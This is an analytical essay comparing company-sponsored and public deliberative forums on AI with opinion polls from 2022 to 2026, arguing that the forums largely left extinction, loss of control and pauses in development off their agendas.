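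CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the Lab, describes the nineteen proposals. They covered how agents should remember a user's behaviour, whether agents should ask clarifying questions before starting tasks and report the ones they complete, whether users need education before using AI, and how agents should handle emotions and relationships. Participants preferred to choose what an agent remembered rather than accept a default. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously when users could not see what the agents were doing. After deliberating, fewer agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive.

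Opinions of AI improved here too. The share who saw a positive impact on their lives rose by about 12 points in Turkey and India, to 87.8% and 83.1%, and by 11.5 points in Nigeria, to 88.7%. In South Africa it rose by only 1.1 points, to 63.8%.

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these regions broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI", and describes "personal superintelligence" as on the horizon. Participants supported an assistant that remembers their preferences and asks before acting, but nothing in CDDRL's account suggests that they heard about superintelligence or said whether they wanted it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* had promised that Meta would disclose more about how it used the results. Meta's page, updated in March 2026, names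 no product change that followed. The Lab also planned calls with past participants to tell them about Meta's response.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the Industry-Wide Forum in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as the first companies. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. The Collective Intelligence Project advised the companies, contributed findings from its international survey and helped vet the briefing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and academics from two Indian institutions also vetted it.

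That survey asked more than a thousand people how AI should behave when it handles money, suggests medical actions or organises family logistics. About eight in ten preferred systems that ask before acting, even if they are slower, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. Among people who use AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Most respondents held the builders of AI primarily accountable for it, ahead of users and regulators.

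Forum participants reached a similar position after discussing the subject. They welcomed agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks, and were open to medical and financial uses if agents had privacy safeguards and asked for final approval. According to Meta, they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents to ask about their cultural norms instead of guessing from their location or language. Neither Meta's summary nor Stanford's gives percentages, so we don't know the largest shifts or whether the promise of final approval turned a minority into a majority.

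The companies' responses were vague. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Meta's Rob Sherman said they showed how companies and researchers could work together, but neither he nor Pineau announced a change to a product.

### Who should make the rules for AI glasses

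The wearables forum came closest to asking about the role of government. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reported the views of the 319 American participants on who should decide how people use AI glasses in public. After deliberating, 67.9% supported leaving it to individuals, guided by social norms, while 38.9% supported leaving it to government and 23.9% to companies. Support for having no rules fell from 35.8% to 24.3%.

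Before deliberation, 31.6% had wanted government to decide. That share rose by about 7 points, but the share who didn't know fell by the same amount and the average rating barely changed, so the rise may not reflect a move towards regulation. Some participants distrusted the government's motives and competence, or doubted that it could enforce rules. For glasses at home, only 15.2% wanted government to decide, though many people said in discussion that companies and governments should provide basic protections, particularly on consent to being recorded. At work and at school, 80.4% wanted the institution to decide, up from 62.7%.

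These answers are weak evidence of whether Americans want government to regulate AI developers, because the proposals were about whether governments should tell people how to use glasses they have bought. Someone could oppose that and still want government to regulate the companies that make the glasses. In the 2023 wiki-survey for OpenAI, a call for sufficient regulation of AI ranked second of 136 statements, and the wearables results don't contradict that.

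The Lab surveyed a control group before and after the event but published a comparison only of the answers given beforehand. Unlike with the 2023 forum, readers therefore cannot tell how much opinion would have shifted without the event. Even the fall in support for having no rules may be partly due to other causes.

The report does show how American opinion moved between forums. In 2023, 49.8% of participants arrived believing that AI had a positive impact on their lives. In 2025, 38.2% did. Each event raised the figure, to 54.4% and 47.2% respectively, but participants in 2025 ended up less favourable than those in 2023 had been at the start. (The Lab's text puts the fall between the two final figures at 9.7 points. It is 7.2.)

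### What the questions leave out

No published proposal from the four forums mentions extinction, loss of human control, AI-built weapons, limits on how capable AI systems may become, or stopping development. The evidence is strongest for 2023, when Chang and colleagues published results for the whole agenda. The evidence for 2024 comes from CDDRL's summary of the nineteen proposals, and the evidence for the Industry-Wide Forum comes from short accounts by Stanford and Meta. The wearables report is also incomplete, since answers about sharing data for AI research appear only in a comparison of urban and rural participants.

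The omission is most striking in the wearables forum because its briefing explained frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The share of participants who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. But as far as the published proposals show, they then answered questions only about glasses.

Some answers do concern control. In 2023, 52% to 68% of participants, depending on the country, agreed that a chatbot built for a particular task should not be able to respond to questions outside it. That would restrict the product without limiting how capable its underlying model could be. In the wearables forum, 72.7% of American participants opposed glasses that decide for themselves when to record, up from 54.7%, and 85.5% wanted to control processing and recording themselves. Only 19.6% would let the AI assistant decide how people may use the glasses in public.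 When asked to imagine most people wearing such glasses in ten years, participants still wanted control, although some expected the technology to manage more on its own by then.

People in very different countries therefore want a human to stay in charge. This preference could reflect concern about catastrophic risk, or only a wish to avoid everyday mistakes, such as an agent booking the wrong flight. The forums did not ask participants for reasons that would distinguish the two.

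The safeguard that participants favoured, final approval of an agent's actions, would also do little against most catastrophic risks. It helps if the agent cannot get around it and the user understands what they are approving. But someone trying to build a biological weapon would approve every step, and a company running powerful agents on its own computers for its own research has no customer whose permission it must seek. People who want an agent to ask before it spends their money may also want strict limits on such systems, but that is a separate demand.

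### Anthropic and OpenAI: consultation without discussion

Other AI companies have consulted the public without bringing people together to talk. In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. About 1,000 Americans voted online on possible principles and could propose their own. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* describes the experiment as one of the Project's "alignment assemblies", which aimed to involve the public in defining what "good" means for AI.

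A constitution can address catastrophic risk more directly than a rule about glasses can, for example through a principle that a model must never help to make weapons. But the exercise still takes the model's existence for granted. Participants could vote on principles for how Anthropic's chatbot should behave, but not on whether the company should build a more powerful one.

Anthropic later interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on a 50% result would be about a third of a percentage point. That precision does not extend to the views of the general public, because people who avoid AI, possibly because they fear it, do not use Claude. Interviews are better than Meta's surveys for finding out what is salient to people, because people can answer in their own words. However, interviewees did not hear from one another, so the interviews recorded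 only views that people already held or worked out alone while answering. In the 2023 Meta forum, a person who liked the idea of a chatbot with a good memory might meet someone who found it creepy, and the second survey recorded whether they changed their mind.

OpenAI instead paid outside teams to experiment with public participation, through grants called Democratic Inputs to AI. The first report from a grant appeared less than a week after Anthropic and the Project announced their constitution, according to Democracy Technologies. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* reports that OpenAI, in its call for applications, described the work as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation and said that AI must have strong public oversight. On that view, a company's consultation can be narrow because governments will deal with the rest.

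### The dispute over company sponsorship

A company that pays for a forum also has some influence over its subject, and it has an interest in questions whose answers it can accept. In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examined the aims, design and results of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta's forums have protections against the cruder kinds of bias. Outside advisers vet the briefings, and Stanford publishes the results. In 2023, participants clearly opposed using people's conversations without their knowledge and making chatbots seem human without telling users. Meta would not have asked about either if it had wanted only approval. The more serious criticism is that Meta chose safe subjects. Advisers can make sure that participants hear both sides of whether glasses should record automatically, but they can't make sure that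 anyone asks about superintelligence.

Meta's stated criteria don't explain the omission. Meta says a suitable topic is significant for society and technology, difficult enough to involve dilemmas, and broad enough to affect a whole category of governance rather than a single product. The question of whether companies should limit the capabilities of their most advanced models meets all three criteria, arguably more easily than the question of whether a chatbot should be allowed to flirt.

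In the companies' defence, they can act on the answers to narrow questions. A forum that leads to a modest change may be worth more than a more ambitious one that has no effect. Meta says that its earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist", a tool that detects speech automatically in public virtual worlds. It could turn the answers about chatbot memory into notifications and settings. If the same participants had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, no product team could have delivered it, and they might reasonably have felt that the company had wasted their time.

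This is a good reason to ask about products, but it does not explain why the forums asked about nothing else. Meta alone decides how much testing a model must pass before release, whether outsiders may download it, and which dangerous abilities would make the company withhold it. Each of these decisions could have been a proposal with arguments for and against. Instead, when announcing the 2023 results, Broxmeyer presented the benefits of openness in AI as something Meta already believed.

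A company might answer that holding back a model alone achieves little if its competitors carry on. This is a real difficulty, and deliberation is supposed to handle such trade-offs. The Industry-Wide Forum brought several developers together, but it also included PayPal and DoorDash. Those two companies have good reason to ask whether an agent should get approval before it pays for something, but they have much less influence over how capable the most advanced models become. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part.

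In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) describe Meta's forums and Anthropic's constitution as promising initial steps, and argue that democratic governance is particularly valuable for decisions with systemic effects on society. By that standard, the companies have tried public participation on less important decisions. This does harm when a sponsor presents the results as public support for its vision of AI, but it need not if everyone reads them only as informed people's views about particular products.

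The choice of questions would matter even more in a larger consultation. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that a global consultation would have to run on AI companies' own platforms, because nothing else reaches enough people quickly enough. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion monthly users. The companies would then own both the platforms and the technology under discussion, so someone else would need the power to set the questions.

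## 2022 to 2026: assemblies and deliberative polls run by universities and public bodies

Since 2022, universities and public bodies, which don't sell chatbots, have run forums on AI in Norway, Taiwan, the United States, Belgium and Switzerland. If extinction and loss of control were missing from Meta's forums because Meta paid for them, those subjects should come up more often in these. Organisers wrote the proposals in Norway, Taiwan and the United States, but citizens wrote their own in Belgium and Switzerland, which gave them more opportunity to raise catastrophic risk.

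### Norway: AI in refugee placement, welfare and parole

In June and September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues asked Norwegians whether the authorities should use AI in decisions about where to settle refugees, whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and which prisoners to parole. They invited 24,001 randomly chosen people, and fewer than 1% joined the study, 118 as participants and 89 as controls (*Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, 2024).

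The researchers used national registers to compare these volunteers with everyone who had not taken part. The volunteers resembled the rest in gender and income, but 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of the others, and a larger share had voted in the last election. Reweighting the sample by age, gender and county hardly changed the results, though it did not correct for education.

Participants read briefing material and discussed the cases in randomly assigned groups. Each group voted on two questions for the experts. Before and after the event, participants and controls rated each use of AI from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

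| Average support | Sick-leave meetings | Refugee placement | Parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, before | 4.32 | 4.28 | 3.58 |
| Participants, after | 5.17 | 5.22 | 4.49 |
| Controls, before | 4.00 | 4.19 | 3.49 |
| Controls, after | 4.06 | 4.26 | 3.42 |

The control group's views barely changed, so nearly all of the change among participants can be attributed to deliberation. Arnesen and colleagues estimate the three effects at between about 0.85 and 1.0 points, all significant at the 1% level. The largest effect in Meta's 2023 forum was 1.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so the Norwegian effects were larger relative to the scale used. On parole, the average participant went from mild opposition to mild support.

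The experiment shows that the deliberative poll raised both participants' knowledge and their support. The abstract published by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law presents this as experimental evidence for a link between the two, but the experiment does not show that the knowledge caused the support. Participants may have become more supportive because the experts seemed trustworthy.

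Critics of biased algorithms often cite their use in parole decisions. If learning about AI mainly alerted people to present harms, support for using it in those decisions should have fallen. The poll included no proposals about catastrophic risk, so it did not measure how participants would have weighed that risk against present harms.

### Taiwan: AI and false information

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held a deliberative poll on how large online platforms should use AI against deepfakes and other false information. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* reports that 447 people attended. The fullest account is the ministry's *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies,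 from which they selected participants to match the population on gender, age and region. They also deliberately recruited about 50 people from the digital industry.

About 88% of the group had at least a college degree, and 93% used a computer or the internet for work. The ministry weighted the answers by gender, age and region but apparently not by education. Its report describes no control group.

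The first topic was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them. Afterwards, 85.3% of participants agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for protecting the integrity of information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. Participants did not have to choose between the two, and at least seven in ten must have agreed with both statements, although these are hard to reconcile. The percentages therefore don't show which regulator people would prefer.

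One proposal, which resembled a pause, would have the government suspend any AI system that breached standards for the integrity of information until someone had reviewed and corrected it. Support remained high, falling from 90.4% to 83.5%. The proposal would penalize products already in use but would not limit the development of more powerful systems. Still, a regulator would need a similar power to switch off a dangerous model, and most participants were comfortable with the government having this one.

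Agreement with most of the other proposals also fell. The largest drop, from 83.1% to 55.6%, was for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content. The ministry does not explain this drop, though participants had read arguments for and against each proposal. Their views of AI also became more mixed. The share who saw AI as having a positive impact on daily life rose by 9 points to 76.5%, while the share who saw a negative impact more than doubled, from 16.1% to 34.9%. In Meta's forums, the reported change was mainly a rise in positive views.

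In April the ministry discussed the results with international technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of letting a government centre evaluate their language models. The ministry also linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law that would make online advertisers disclose deepfakes, but it does not say whether the poll influenced the draft.

### Colorado: fairness in automated decisions

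Despite its broad title, the October 2025 deliberative poll *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* dealt with the proposals in a single Colorado law, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The law concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI. The national and Colorado samples discussed the use of such systems in work, healthcare and housing, as well as consumer rights and companies' legal duties. The Colorado sample had its own control group of 67 people.

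The law itself shows how specific these subjects were. The law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the original version required companies to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". A company using a high-risk system had to assess its impact and tell people before using it to make an important decision about them. Colorado had narrowed the law by July 2026.

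People wrongly rejected by a tenant-screening program would have good reason to care about these rules, but a company could obey all of them while training a model that can help design a biological weapon. The participants' answers are therefore evidence of what informed Americans think about fairness and accountability in automated decisions. They don't show that Americans put fairness ahead of catastrophic risk, because catastrophic risk wasn't on the agenda.

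### Belgium: citizens choose the themes

In 2024 the Belgian government, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, asked 60 citizens for their vision of AI in Europe. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), states that the organisers sent 16,200 letters to random addresses and got 1,170 positive replies. They deliberately over-represented young people and sent half of the letters to people in less favourable economic circumstances. The panel met in Brussels on three weekends between February and April, and only three members dropped out.

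Members began by watching demonstrations of 15 applications in fields such as health, defence and the media. The organisers chose this over an opening lecture on the challenges of AI, which they thought would frame the debate. Members then put questions to experts and named the themes they wanted to pursue. This makes the panel better evidence of what stands out to citizens than a poll in which organisers write every proposal. But the demonstrations showed what AI could already do, and one of the panel's guiding questions was what Europe should focus on over the next five years. Neither encouraged members to think about systems much more capable than those they had seen.

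The panel's nine key messages cover work, education, economic power, scientific research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human involvement in decisions. None is about extinction or machines escaping human control. When members wrote of "losing control", they meant that Europe might lose its say over which AI products foreign companies develop.

Even so, the panel did not treat AI as an ordinary technology. Its introduction includes a poem by a member, Jonny, who compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom and warns that "the genie is out of the bottle". The message on global agreements cites existing treaties on nuclear weapons, climate and landmines, and members wanted similar ones on the ethics of AI (including its use in war), its climate impact and social justice.

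The citizens' views on human control varied with the setting. In medicine, they thought it better for a person to make the final decision. In war, they insisted that humans bear ultimate responsibility, but they could accept a machine's decision if people had controlled the data that went into it. They also hoped that an unemotional system might sometimes decide against entering a conflict. They asked for closer supervision of diagnoses than of weapons, so support for a "human in the loop" is a poor guide to how much people fear autonomous weapons.

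The panel mostly wanted Europe to move faster on AI. It called for more investment and quicker political decisions, and it worried that global agreements could slow European AI and benefit other powers. Members compared Europe's position with that of its competitors, but did not consider whether everyone should slow down together, which would not put Europe at a disadvantage.

The panel approved its messages almost unanimously. The report gives no vote totals but records the objections. Two members doubted that the panel knew enough to say anything about the economic system, two criticised parts of the message on the environment, and one abstained on the message about human involvement because he felt he couldn't contribute much to the debate. The report records no objection that the messages took the dangers too lightly.

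Members also rated their attitudes from 1 to 5 before and after the panel. Trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers say this confirms the "transformative nature" of citizen panels, but they report no control group. The most surprising change was in the belief that AI threatens employment, which fell from 2.9 to 1.5 even though the panel's first message, on work, warned of unemployment, lower pay and less money for social security. Perhaps members worried less because they thought the retraining they recommended would work. The recommendations do not rank the members' fears.

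### French-speaking Switzerland: from the survey to the assembly

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 is particularly useful because its organisers surveyed the public first, and the survey covered both kinds of risk. The EPFL AI Center, at the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, ran the project with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), it wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 completed the questionnaire. They said how concerned they were about six possible problems:

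| Problem | Share concerned |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking and cyberattacks | 81% |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% |
| Loss of privacy and misuse of personal data | 65% |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% |
| Job losses | 59% |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% |

More people worried about uncontrollable AI than about jobs or bias. The report's executive summary omits this finding and goes directly from privacy to job losses, so someone who read just the summary would think the public was concerned only with present harms.

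The survey also asked what Swiss AI policy should put first, allowing up to two answers. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 68% of respondents chose data protection, 41% chose ethical guidelines and transparency, and 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. The full report gives only shares of all answers, but these imply that about 17% of respondents chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers. Respondents were almost equally concerned about uncontrollable AI and job losses, but when limited to two priorities, more than twice as many chose preventing dangerous AI.

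This is some of the clearest evidence that members of the public can rank loss of control above a familiar economic harm. However, some of the 40% may have been thinking of cyberattacks, because "dangerous" AI could include AI that helps hackers, and there was no separate option for malicious use, the most common concern. The response rate was also only about 10%, and the organisers suspect that people who felt they knew little about AI were less likely to reply.

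Of the respondents, 177 were willing and able to spend four days in an assembly. The organisers selected 40 by a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and politics. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents, but the lottery corrected this, and 37.5% of the final group had a university-level education.

On the first two days, members heard from Marcel Salathé (co-director of the EPFL AI Center), Olga Baranova (of the digital policy group CH++) and two members of parliament. The report lists topics including how AI works, the computing power and energy it needs, Swiss AI projects, data security and regulation. Members then identified eight groups of issues and held a preference vote. On the third day they reduced the eight groups to five, partly by merging some. On the fourth they drafted proposals for society and for policymakers, settling disagreements by vote.

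| Issue | Proposals for society | Proposals for policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the state | Politicians, experts and citizens to assess the national strategy together; stronger research | A federal office for AI; lasting funds for AI research |
| Access and healthy use | Support for groups that teach people about AI and deal with dependency; local events that favour human contact | Pools of experts for training and prevention; more money for sport, culture and social life |
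| Work | Protective measures and updated training; money from unions and professional bodies for retraining | A tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; help with changing careers |
| Human and AI-made works | A label for human creations; a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI | Federal backing for the label; stronger copyright |
| Responsible practice | Courses on data protection, scams and the dangers of AI | Legislation and an independent audit body; a federal task force on cybercrime |

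(The report counts 20 proposals but prints 19.)

None of these proposals would ban a type of system, limit AI's capabilities or slow its development. The audit body would check products against ethical criteria and good practice, and an ambitious government might extend those checks to dangerous capabilities. The task force responds directly to the public's main worry and might prevent some serious attacks. The assembly's other concerns were jobs, copyright, education and preserving human contact.

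The preamble, which the organisers compiled from members' spontaneous remarks, goes further. It says that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but its proposed remedy is for politicians to act faster. It also calls for limits on the "autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems", which is the closest the assembly came to raising loss of control. But the same text urges people to keep human friends and asks that everyone remain free not to use AI, so members may have been thinking mainly of everyday dependence. None of the proposals includes a rule setting such limits on autonomy.

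Members had encountered the idea of uncontrollable AI, since the survey they had all received included a question about it. It is hard to say why the idea didn't lead to a proposal. The report lists no expert session on it, doesn't name the one issue of eight that members set aside as a separate theme, and gives no vote counts. Members may have narrowly rejected a ban on certain systems, or nobody may have thought of proposing one.

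The organisers had an interest in one of the results, the assembly's call for sustained funding for AI research. Its examples included EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL researchers help to build. The People's Panel on AI had similarly endorsed its organisers' cause of giving citizens a larger role. Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently did not feel manipulated, though they would have noticed a biased speaker more easily than a subject that had been left out. Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. The change was statistically significant, but again there was no control group.

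### A European panel and a stakeholder event

In the autumn of 2026, the European Commission held a larger forum, the Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, on democracy in general. According to the Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*, recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places in all 27 member states, and a lottery among those interested determined the final group. Going door to door probably reached people who would never join the opt-in lists that some other organisers use.

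About 150 citizens on the European Citizens' Panel on democratic resilience finished their work on 22 November with 23 recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists AI among the main topics, alongside technological sovereignty, safe social media and the integrity of information. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) describes recommendations on lifelong learning, critical thinking and closer ties between citizens and institutions. Because the panel dealt with AI as one of several influences on democracy, members had no particular reason to compare AI's dangers with one another, and the panel adds little evidence on how citizens weigh them.

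The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls the Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, a one-day event held in spring 2026, a "stakeholder assembly". It differed from a citizens' assembly in that its 99 participants were not a random sample, so their views cannot be taken as those of the population. They came from government, the National Health Service, finance, universities and civil society as well as the wider public. They recommended investment in skills and computing, a test of public benefit before companies can use Scottish health data, and a permanent citizens' assembly on AI with randomly selected members. The professor who designed the event holds a chair in democratic innovation, which may have given the proposal for a permanent assembly more prominence.

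### Votes on a pause or superintelligence

The published reports on the Norwegian, Taiwanese, Belgian and Swiss forums record no vote on extinction risk, superintelligence or a pause in AI development, though a randomly selected group elsewhere may have held one. Company sponsorship cannot fully explain the narrow agendas of Meta's forums, because public sponsors also asked about particular uses of AI, and citizens who could choose their own themes still wrote mostly about work, education and false information.

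This does not mean that participants decided against a pause. In Norway and Taiwan, they had no proposal for a pause to consider. In Belgium and Switzerland, they could have written one, but the programmes concentrated on existing AI applications and on what Europe or Switzerland could do.

Catastrophic AI risk is simple enough to explain to the public. In a survey on AI regulation, the Program for Public Consultation (2024) told respondents about the economic benefits of AI and then about fears that people could use more powerful programs to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons systems. Respondents read this material alone without discussing it, so the survey was not a deliberative forum. But an assembly could use a similar briefing, then hear from experts who disagree about the danger and vote on what to do.

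## 2025 and 2026: polls show growing support for slowing AI

Pollsters have asked the public about extinction and slowing AI development, which forums mostly left off their agendas. By September 2026, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and larger majorities said they would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. It is harder to tell how much these views have spread since 2023, or how much extinction matters to people compared with jobs, privacy and fake videos.

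### The pace of AI

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that 27% thought the pace was about right.

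In February, Pew Research Center had asked a similar question but let people say they weren't sure. According to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said too quickly, 19% said about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% weren't sure. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people without a firm view tend to say "about right" when they have to choose, and that the share saying "too fast" hardly depends on whether people can say they aren't sure.

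Two YouGov polls taken a few weeks apart differ more. In early May 2026, 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast. At the end of the month, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of Independents said so, so the national figure was below 71%, probably by several points. Fox News asked registered voters about the *use* of AI instead of its development, and about 60% said it was moving too quickly. In all of these polls, about 60% to 71% say "too fast" and no more than 8% say "too slow", so the finding doesn't depend on one pollster's wording.

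But the poll result doesn't reveal much about what people think is going wrong. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose "No. 1 concern" was the loss of jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Someone worried about superintelligence could give the pollster the same answer as him.

The wording has a larger effect on how many people seem to like AI. Roser compared five recent surveys of American attitudes and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer. Its negative share was almost the same, at 53%, but 34% expected more good. The questions differ in other ways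 too, but many people who choose the middle answer evidently see some good in AI. Pew's 9% includes only enthusiasts, so it doesn't show that nine in ten Americans expect nothing good from AI.

### What people would give up for safety

Large majorities of Americans choose safety over speed when polls ask them to weigh the two. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Asked to choose, 81% said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% said the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a similar result from Gallup: 80% wanted the government to keep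 rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about leaked medical records would have given the same answer as someone who feared an AI takeover.

In May 2025, an Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults found that 77% wanted businesses to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", as AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports. That wording is hard to disagree with because it combines going slowly with getting AI right, which few people oppose.

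Support for slowing or pausing AI differed by 20 percentage points between two surveys by the polling firm Verasight. In January 2024, Verasight told respondents that some people want to speed up AI development because it will improve lives and enrich economies, while others want to slow it down because of safety risks. *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports that 47% sided with slowing down, 24% with speeding up and 29% with neither. In the summer of 2025, Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on "AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67% in favour, 16% opposed and 17% unsure.

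The 20-point difference over eighteen months may partly reflect how the questions were worded. The 2025 question mentioned no benefits of AI, cited experts on only one side, and described a temporary pause limited to very capable systems. The lack of a counter-argument may not be the main reason for the gap, since YouGov's 2023 experiment found that including the critics' case made little difference to support for a six-month pause. Support may depend more on what people thought they would be giving up. In 2024, Verasight's respondents weighed slower development against better lives and richer economies, and fewer than half chose slower development. Quinnipiac's respondents weighed safety only against being at the forefront of innovation, which most people do not need.

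Support is also much lower for stopping than for slowing. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do; 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that month that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Verasight didn't offer slower development as an option, so its 67% probably includes many people who would have settled for that. Groups that want to prohibit superhuman AI therefore can't count on everyone who supports a pause. Even so, 30% is a large minority for a proposal that no major developer has adopted.

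### How many people fear extinction

Three polls from 2026 give very different impressions of how many Americans fear extinction. Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about future AI threatening human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens the same question it had first used in 2023, between 31 March and 2 April, and found 45% concerned. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% thought extinction was likely.

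| Pollster | Date in 2026 | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September | How concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | March to April | How concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | May to June | How likely it was that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |

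These results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about a possible threat to humanity, which is a milder outcome than the one YouGov asked about because humanity could survive it. The Argument asked people to judge likelihood, and someone can be concerned about an outcome without judging how likely it is.

YouGov also let people say they were not sure, and 18% did, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among those who gave YouGov an opinion, 54% were concerned. The "not sure" option could account for about 9 of the 28 points between the two polls. The remaining 19 must come from the wording, the five months between the polls and the samples, which differ because YouGov's panel is opt-in.

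Headlines can make a cautious poll answer sound dramatic. In mid-September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a new poll. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, attributed it to Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described what seems to be the same poll more soberly, saying that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a "moderate risk". People who choose that answer may well want the government to act, but they aren't necessarily terrified.

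Mentioning AI in a poll question may itself produce some of the concern. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. This is slightly lower than the figure for AI alone, though it should be higher because it also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The 2023 polls had the same inconsistency, with more people worried about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause.

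### Extinction beside other worries

YouGov's survey of March and April 2026 covered 15 other possible effects of AI. Each respondent rated ten of them, chosen at random, and everyone answered the extinction question separately at the end.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
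| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| The erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Manipulation of human behaviour | 53% | 80% |
| Fewer face-to-face social interactions | 47% | 78% |
| The replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| The creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| The reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 65% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

About 730 people rated each of the first nine, so the margin of error is 4 to 5 points after YouGov's weighting. Deepfakes clearly worry more people than job losses do. Job losses, weapons and the loss of human contact are effectively tied. Extinction is far behind all 15, including bias, which was rated lowest.

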